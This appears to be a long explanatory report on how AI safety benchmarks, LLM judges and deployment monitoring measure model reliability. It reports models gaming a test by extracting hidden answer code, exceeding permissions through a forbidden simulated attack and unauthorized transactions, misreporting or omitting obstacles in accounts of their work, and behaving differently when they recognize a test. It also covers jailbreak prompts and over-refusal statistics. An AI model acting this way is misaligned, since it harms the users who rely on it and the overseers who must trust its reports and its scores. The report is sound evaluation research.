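The last fault mainly concerns agents, and the Princeton group's compliance metric covers it. Needless refusal is easy to overlook, because a model that refuses everything can get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 538 harmful questions and 8,877 disguised versions of them, acknowledges that it cannot measure needless refusal because it contains no harmless requests. HELM Safety, a current suite from Stanford, measures needless refusal with a test called XSTest. The suite's other four tests cover social bias; self-harm and abuse; harassment and misinformation; and hostile conversations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

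### From a prompt to a grade

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include most of the large AI companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 1.0 turns a chatbot's answers into a grade.

MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts from those written by three suppliers: a practice set for developers and a hidden set for official grading. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, which range from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. Some prompts are direct requests for harmful material. In others, the user tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher. None simulates an attack by an expert who adapts to the model's replies.

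Several language models then judge whether each answer breaks a written standard. MLCommons trained some of these judges on answers labeled by three people each. It keeps the judges and the rule for combining their verdicts secret, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter a system's answers and get a perfect score for a flawed system.

The score is the percentage of answers that break the standard. MLCommons compares it with a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column below shows what each grade would require if the reference score were 2%.

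| Grade | Condition | Violations allowed in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 720 or more |

A grade can fall while a system stays the same, because the reference improves as better small models appear. The grade also does not measure whether advice is correct. Under the standard, medical advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, so a chatbot that gave a wrong dose and suggested seeing a doctor would pass.

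The benchmark has since grown into a family of benchmarks with 59,624 prompts and results for 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few do so for safety, fairness and similar benchmarks.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a chatbot breaks AILuminate's standard in 180 of 12,000 answers, or 1.5%. If the reference score is 2%, the chatbot is graded Good. But if all 180 violations came from the 1,000 prompts about suicide and self-harm, it would fail 18% of those prompts. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, which would expose the problem, but a buyer who read only the overall grade would miss it.

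Averages over different properties are even harder to interpret. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents TrustGen, which tests text, image and vision-language models. TrustGen generates new test cases for each evaluation, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. One module collects source material, for instance with a web-browsing agent, a second turns it into prompts, and a third varies their wording. Each property gets a score out of 100, and the overall score is the plain average of these scores.

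The image model CogView-3-Plus had the highest average, 74.96, ahead of DALL-E 3 at 72.52. CogView scored only 71 for safety, compared with 94 for DALL-E 3, but came out ahead because it scored higher for privacy and fairness. DALL-E 3 would overtake it if safety had just over one and a half times the weight of each other property. A company that makes picture books for children would probably want to give safety at least that much weight.

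An average can also hide a mistake in the data. In TrustGen's results, 16 of the 19 language models have fairness and privacy scores that are identical to two decimal places. Two separate tests would hardly ever match that often, so one column probably contains copied figures. The mistake affects the ranking because the leading models' averages are so close. OpenAI's o1-mini ranks first with 82.75, and GPT-4o is third with 82.64. Without the privacy column, GPT-4o would rank first and o1-mini sixth.

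On HELM Safety, most models from 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98. Stanford HAI suggests that the tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to separate the leading models. A model could average 0.90 while scoring 0.98 on four of the five tests and 0.58 on the fifth.

A model can also score well on one property and poorly on another. Stanford HAI describes a 2024 comparison of 11 models in which GPT-4 led on robustness and accuracy, while the much weaker Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxicity. No single ranking would suit both a public helpline and a company that wants to sort its own documents.

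### Errors made by the grader

People can't read millions of answers, so most safety tests rely on language models as judges. A judge can flag a safe answer or miss an unsafe one. If p is the true share of unsafe answers, a is the share of safe answers that the judge flags and b is the share of unsafe answers that it misses, the reported rate is

r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

*SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defense for models that take spoken input, gives figures for a and b. People and a judge model labeled the same 500 answers. The judge flagged as unsafe 43 of the 314 answers that people considered safe (13.7%) and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe (1.6%). It therefore labeled 45.2% of the answers unsafe, while people labeled 37.2% unsafe.

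The same error rates would distort a safer model's score far more. If 1% of a model's answers were unsafe, this judge would report 14.5%. If 2% were unsafe, it would report 15.4%, so doubling the rate of unsafe answers would barely change the score.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

But the correction requires an accurate value for a. With 314 safe answers, the estimate of 13.7% could be off by about 4 points either way, which is too much uncertainty to measure a failure rate of 1%.

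*SARSteer* argues that the judge's caution makes the defense look less effective than it is. That holds if the judge is equally cautious with and without the defense. But the judge often reacted to an answer's topic rather than its content, and a defense can change how answers discuss a topic, so the bias could make the defense look either less or more effective than it is.

Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate. They designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges also flag many safe answers. The resulting error band for a system can span more than one grade. They argue that comparing systems with a reference largely offsets the error, because the same bias affects the reference.

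The bias doesn't cancel, however. Suppose a system truly breaks the standard in 1% of answers and the reference in 4%, so their ratio is 0.25 and the grade should be Very Good. If the judges also flag 3% of safe answers, the measured rates become about 4.0% and 6.9%, the ratio rises to 0.58, and the grade drops to Good. False alarms also make the top grade hard to reach, since even a perfectly safe system would miss Excellent if the judges flagged more than one safe answer in a thousand. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system has received that grade in AILuminate 1.0 or in the later test with hostile prompts, and judge error may be part of the reason.

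Two judge models can agree on most answers and still report different failure rates. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku to label 35,005 answers to harmful requests as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The two judges gave the same label to 89% of the answers, mostly because both recognized refusals. Claude labeled 8.3% of answers as full compliance, and Llama labeled 5.6%. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one judge labeled as full compliance, only 41% received that label from both.

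LLM judges are less reliable in some subjects than in others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at detecting violent content than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, where judges often disagreed about the same input.

Deliberate attacks on the tested model make judging harder, because they can produce garbled or unusual answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified answers and found that under such conditions they did only slightly better than chance on average. An attack may therefore seem to succeed more often just because judges wrongly flag its outputs as harmful. Judges can also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by up to 24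 percentage points. When answers were altered specifically to deceive the judges, some judges passed every harmful answer.

### Failures too rare for the test

Even a perfect judge can only grade failures that occur during the test. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate when no failures are seen, which is roughly 3/n for large n. For example, 300 trials without a failure bound the rate at about 1%.

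That is a weak guarantee for a busy service. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Even if a system passed all 12,000 AILuminate prompts, its failure rate could still be 0.025%, or 250 failures per million similar requests.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeating a prompt does not add an independent one. Suppose 1% of harmful prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. A test of 300 different prompts would miss the problem about 5% of the time. A test that sent 100 prompts three times each would also have 300 results, but would miss the problem 37% of the time.

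### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models. A question that a model refuses in a test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability, and it can be 0.001 for one refused question and 0.00001 for another.

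The most dangerous questions matter most, so the method forecasts how dangerous the worst one will be as the number of questions grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from the ten most dangerous questions in the test. For example, suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability Q of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a Q of at least 0.001. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, it reaches 5.18 at 10,000 questions and 3.89 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions is therefore forecast to have an elicitation probability of about 2%, twenty times the 0.1% expected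 for the worst of 1,000.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

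Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Most of these tests used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, as a convenient substitute for harm. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a key ingredient, which is still a crude way to recognize usable instructions. The average error in that experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst question would succeed in more than half its attempts.

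Many small chances can also add up. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though no single question reliably produces one. Jones and colleagues observed this pattern in their data and forecast the total risk from 1,000 test questions, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while popular services handle billions of requests. The test questions and the later questions also came from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, so forecasts based on earlier questions could be far too low.

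Measuring each elicitation probability also takes a lot of computation. A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 samples to find with 95% confidence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples with importance sampling. The tester alters the model to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more probable in the altered model counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another method and suggests using its estimates as inputs for Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Customers of a closed model cannot use this kind of importance sampling, because altering the model requires access to its internal states.

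### Does a refusal hold when the request is repeated?

Anyone who can send requests to a model can check whether it refuses the same request every time. Larsen sent 876 direct requests for harmful help to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose answers received more than one label.

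| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. The average fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

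Some of the changes came from the judge rather than the model. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to each of 154 requests, but the judge labeled 9 of those sets inconsistently. If the judge was inconsistent at the same rate on the other requests, it could account for about 51 of the model's 81 changes at that temperature. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 identical sets, so most of the changes probably came from Llama's answers. A tester can easily measure the judge's inconsistency by sending it the same answer several times.

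How much the labels varied depended heavily on the type of request. For 89% of requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs had the same label, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how firmly a model refuses the most dangerous requests. Larsen also tested only small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

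Larsen reports that a single run with Llama matched the "ground truth" for 92.5% of requests, but this "ground truth" is only the most common label in the model's own 20 runs. For safety, the most common label can be the wrong measure. Suppose a model refuses a request in 18 runs and complies in 2. The majority label is refusal, yet someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Voting, which Larsen recommends for high-stakes decisions, would hide this risk. A better measure is pass^k, the chance that the model refuses in all k runs.

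In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%), at least one of the 20 runs produced full compliance. Larsen calculated that an attacker would typically need only two attempts for these combinations. Twenty runs can miss rarer failures, since a request that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of never succeeding in 20 runs.

Repeating a request cannot show whether a model would still refuse it if it were reworded. Ghosh and colleagues report an early experiment by the company PRISM Eval in which a program rewrote harmful prompts after seeing how a model responded. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. MLCommons tested 39 models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards, and all of them did worse than on the ordinary safety test. A model could therefore refuse a plainly worded request every time and still answer a disguised version.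 It might also recognize a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use.

A high consistency score does not indicate safety either. Larsen's stability index is the agreement rate applied to the labels, so a model that complied with every harmful request in every run would get a perfect score. Among the four models, Gemma was the most stable but refused the fewest harmful requests, while Qwen 3 refused the most and changed its label on the most requests. Four models are too few to establish a pattern.

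## Do scores measured before release hold in use?

A model may do worse in use than in testing because users ask different questions, because somebody changes the model or the software around it, or because the model recognized the test and behaved differently.

### When users' questions differ from the test

Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones. On a test with four easy questions for every hard one, it scores 88%. If customers then ask two easy questions for every three hard ones, it gets 74% right, although the model has not changed. If it gives every answer a confidence of 90%, its calibration also worsens, with the gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 2 points to 16. Researchers call such a change in the mix of questions "distribution shift". This shift also invalidates the guarantees of conformal prediction.

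Developers often deliberately make tests harder than ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a flagship model released in September, gives scores for difficult conversations modeled on real traffic. It also counts factual errors in conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. OpenAI warns that neither result reflects the error rate in ordinary traffic, so a buyer cannot use them to predict how often the model will fail.

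Such tests can also exaggerate the difference between an old model and a new one. Suppose two equally good models each fail on their own random 10% of questions. If a tester keeps only the questions that the older model failed, that model scores 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Automated attackers wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. The effect may also explain part of GPT-6 Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the flagged conversations, if some of those conversations came from Sol's users.

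Simulated deployment comes closer to real use. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex and labeled the runs for misbehavior. It received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehavior than Sol on the same tasks. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about its internal use, since outside customers have different tasks. The labels also relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect less revealing reasoning.

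### When the model or its software changes

Two scores published under the same model name may be for different versions of the model. In the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Testers also make mistakes. Nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

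A model's settings can affect its reliability as much as its version does. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October. GPT-6.1 Terra failed on 16.7% of prompts at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at maximum effort when OpenAI tested it on an internal set of prompts that tend to cause errors. A customer who chose the model for its 4.3% failure rate but ran it at low effort to save money could get about four times as many errors on similar prompts.

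The instructions given to a model can have an even larger effect. OpenAI tested agents on workplace tasks with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI's users get this policy by default, but a developer who writes a new scaffold without it should expect results closer to the higher figures.

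### When the model recognizes the test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. OpenAI has since described a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen. Metagaming increased during some training aimed at capabilities, and it appeared in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

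Newer models show more evaluation awareness. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. According to its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 and 2026 percentages do not form a single trend, because they come from different models and tests. Counts based on written reasoning also miss cases where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

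Sometimes a test gives agents an obvious clue that they are being tested. Researchers at Princeton University found that the file paths their scaffold had been passing to agents contained the name of the GAIA benchmark.

The effect on a score depends on how often the model recognizes the test and how it behaves when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs, recognizes the test in 41% of them, and never misbehaves when it does. All the misbehavior then comes from the other 59% of runs, so the rate in ordinary use would be about 5%. If the model recognized the test in 95% of runs, the same 3% would imply a rate of 60%. When a model recognizes nearly every test, a low failure rate is weak evidence that the model will rarely misbehave in ordinary use.

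Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in simulated security work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out a forbidden attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but went ahead because it considered the action harmless. The institute said that awareness of the simulation may have affected Astra's behavior, but still counted these actions as failures to follow instructions.

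RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes OpenAI research with a similar result. The models that metagamed more often were more reliable about respecting warnings in real work than in similar tests. Testers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use. OpenAI proposes making tests more realistic.

### One model, three time horizons

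A model that reasons about grading may also exploit the grader. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

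| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

For example, suppose a model solves two of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester leaves those five tasks out. Only counting cheating as success puts the model above 50%, and so places tasks of this length within its time horizon. Excluding Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

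Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done within the rules. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also says that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

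### An audit of a model on users' devices

In August 2026, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*) tried the methods in the earlier sections on a product already in use, the language model that Apple builds into its devices. The model has about 3 billion parameters, and outside developers can use it in their apps, typically without a server to check its answers. Apple's technical report gives results for specialized versions that those developers cannot use, so its scores do not describe what their customers get. The auditors used only the public interface, which returns no token probabilities.

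On about 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and its ECE was 0.70, which implies only about 29% of its answers were right. The AUROC of 0.47 is the more serious problem, because recalibration would not fix it.

The model also misjudged when to decline. It confidently answered 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist, but refused to summarize 18% of 310 harmless texts. Apple's more permissive setting made no difference to these refusals.

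Users had little chance of spotting the errors themselves. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using 15 visible features, such as length, readability and hedging. Its AUROC was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.525 to 0.571. Because the interval excludes 0.5, the features carry some information, though too little to be useful. Pandey and colleagues nevertheless call the result statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their own figures, errors from Google's Gemma were slightly harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.542, although they say that no comparison model's errors were as hard to detect.

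Agreement between samples worked much better. The auditors drew five samples per question and withheld the answer when disagreement exceeded a threshold they had set on separate questions. These are the results for 103 trivia questions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 103 | 44 | 59 | 42.7% |
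| Abstaining on disagreement | 29 | 24 | 5 | 82.8% |

The filter removed 54 wrong answers and 20 right ones, reducing coverage to 28.2%. If abstaining does neither harm nor good, the filter is worth using whenever a wrong answer does more than about 0.37 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But an app that left nearly three quarters of questions unanswered would frustrate many users, and five samples take more time and battery power than one. With only 29 answers, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is also wide, from about 65% to 92%. The five remaining errors passed the filter because their samples agreed closely enough, as happens with self-consistent errors.

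On 76 questions with false premises, the filter cut confident false answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. Invented details probably vary between samples, which would make them easy for the filter to catch. But abstaining was the right response to every question, so a filter that blocked every answer would have scored better.

Pandey and colleagues did not record which build of the model or operating system they tested in their audit. If someone repeats the audit and gets different results, it will be hard to tell whether an Apple update caused the change.

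### Monitoring without ground truth

A company can watch for changes in a deployed model by asking it the same questions every week. Princeton University recommends this kind of regular retesting to catch silent deterioration. If the company asks each question several times, it can use Raj and colleagues' test for altered tasks to separate the effect of an update from ordinary variation, comparing last month's runs with this month's instead of the original task with the altered one. Keeping the questions private makes them less likely to end up in training data.

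The company can also track the agreement rate and the share of abstentions on customers' real questions. Comparing these results with those from the fixed set helps identify the cause of a problem. If agreement falls on real questions but stays level on the fixed set, customers have probably started asking different things. If it falls on both, the model or its software has probably changed.

Neither record shows whether the answers are right. Suppose a system answers only when all five samples agree, and every right answer passes that test. Let e be the share of questions the model gets wrong and u the share of those errors that are unanimous. Then

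coverage = 1 − e + eu

selective risk = eu / (1 − e + eu)

The company can observe coverage, but many combinations of e and u produce the same coverage. For 1,000 questions, the table shows two updates that would look identical without labels.

| | Before the update | Errors become more uniform | Model learns more answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unanimous | 800 | 800 | 900 |
| Wrong, unanimous | 50 | 150 | 50 |
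| Wrong, scattered | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Coverage | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Selective risk | 5.9% | 15.8% | 5.3% |

The update in the middle column adds no knowledge to the model and nearly triples the error rate among its answers. Yet the system appears to have improved after either update, because agreement rises and abstentions fall from 15% to 5%.

The company can tell the two cases apart by checking a random sample of answers by hand. Among 100 answers, it would expect about 16 errors in the first case and 5 in the second, a difference it would usually notice. Smaller changes require much larger samples. Reliably detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% takes roughly 8,000 labeled answers from before the change and 8,000 from after it.

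The sample has to include unanimous answers, because staff who check only low-agreement cases will never see the 150 errors that reached customers. Complaints can't replace this check, since people rarely report errors they don't notice, and the audit of Apple's model suggests that confident errors can be very hard to notice. Labeling some withheld answers too would show how many correct ones the filter is blocking.

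According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI's approach to alignment also combines three kinds of evidence. Fixed tests compare generations of models, observation of deployed models shows how they behave in real work, and AI agents audit the models for failures that the other two miss. The audit results depend on the agents' methods and resources, and do not show how often a failure occurs in practice.

### How developers and governments use the results

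OpenAI uses some test results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Help Net Security explains that such a model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI still released two models that reached this level, GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, with added protections. It also required alignment tests before letting its staff use GPT-6 Astra widely.

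Test results can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which is useful unless a task requires something the user has not allowed. An accuracy score could have hidden this problem, because an agent that ignores a restriction may finish more tasks.

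Jain's quoted remarks give no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported poorly to users, and a comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra reports better than the shelved model.

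More model releases may be delayed. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), published on 24 November, relays an Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models might never reach the public. OpenAI told Axios that its safety requirements could delay launches, and Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of training to strengthen safety. Neither company announced a general halt to releases.

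Governments have taken part too, though it is less clear how much test results counted. thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6* that only customers approved by the White House could use that model at first. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra provided evidence from outside OpenAI, but the company's usual safeguards were off. The 29.2% attack rate therefore shows what the model might do if those safeguards failed, and is weak evidence of how often the public version would attack.

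Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, because its own time-horizon estimates were unreliable. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
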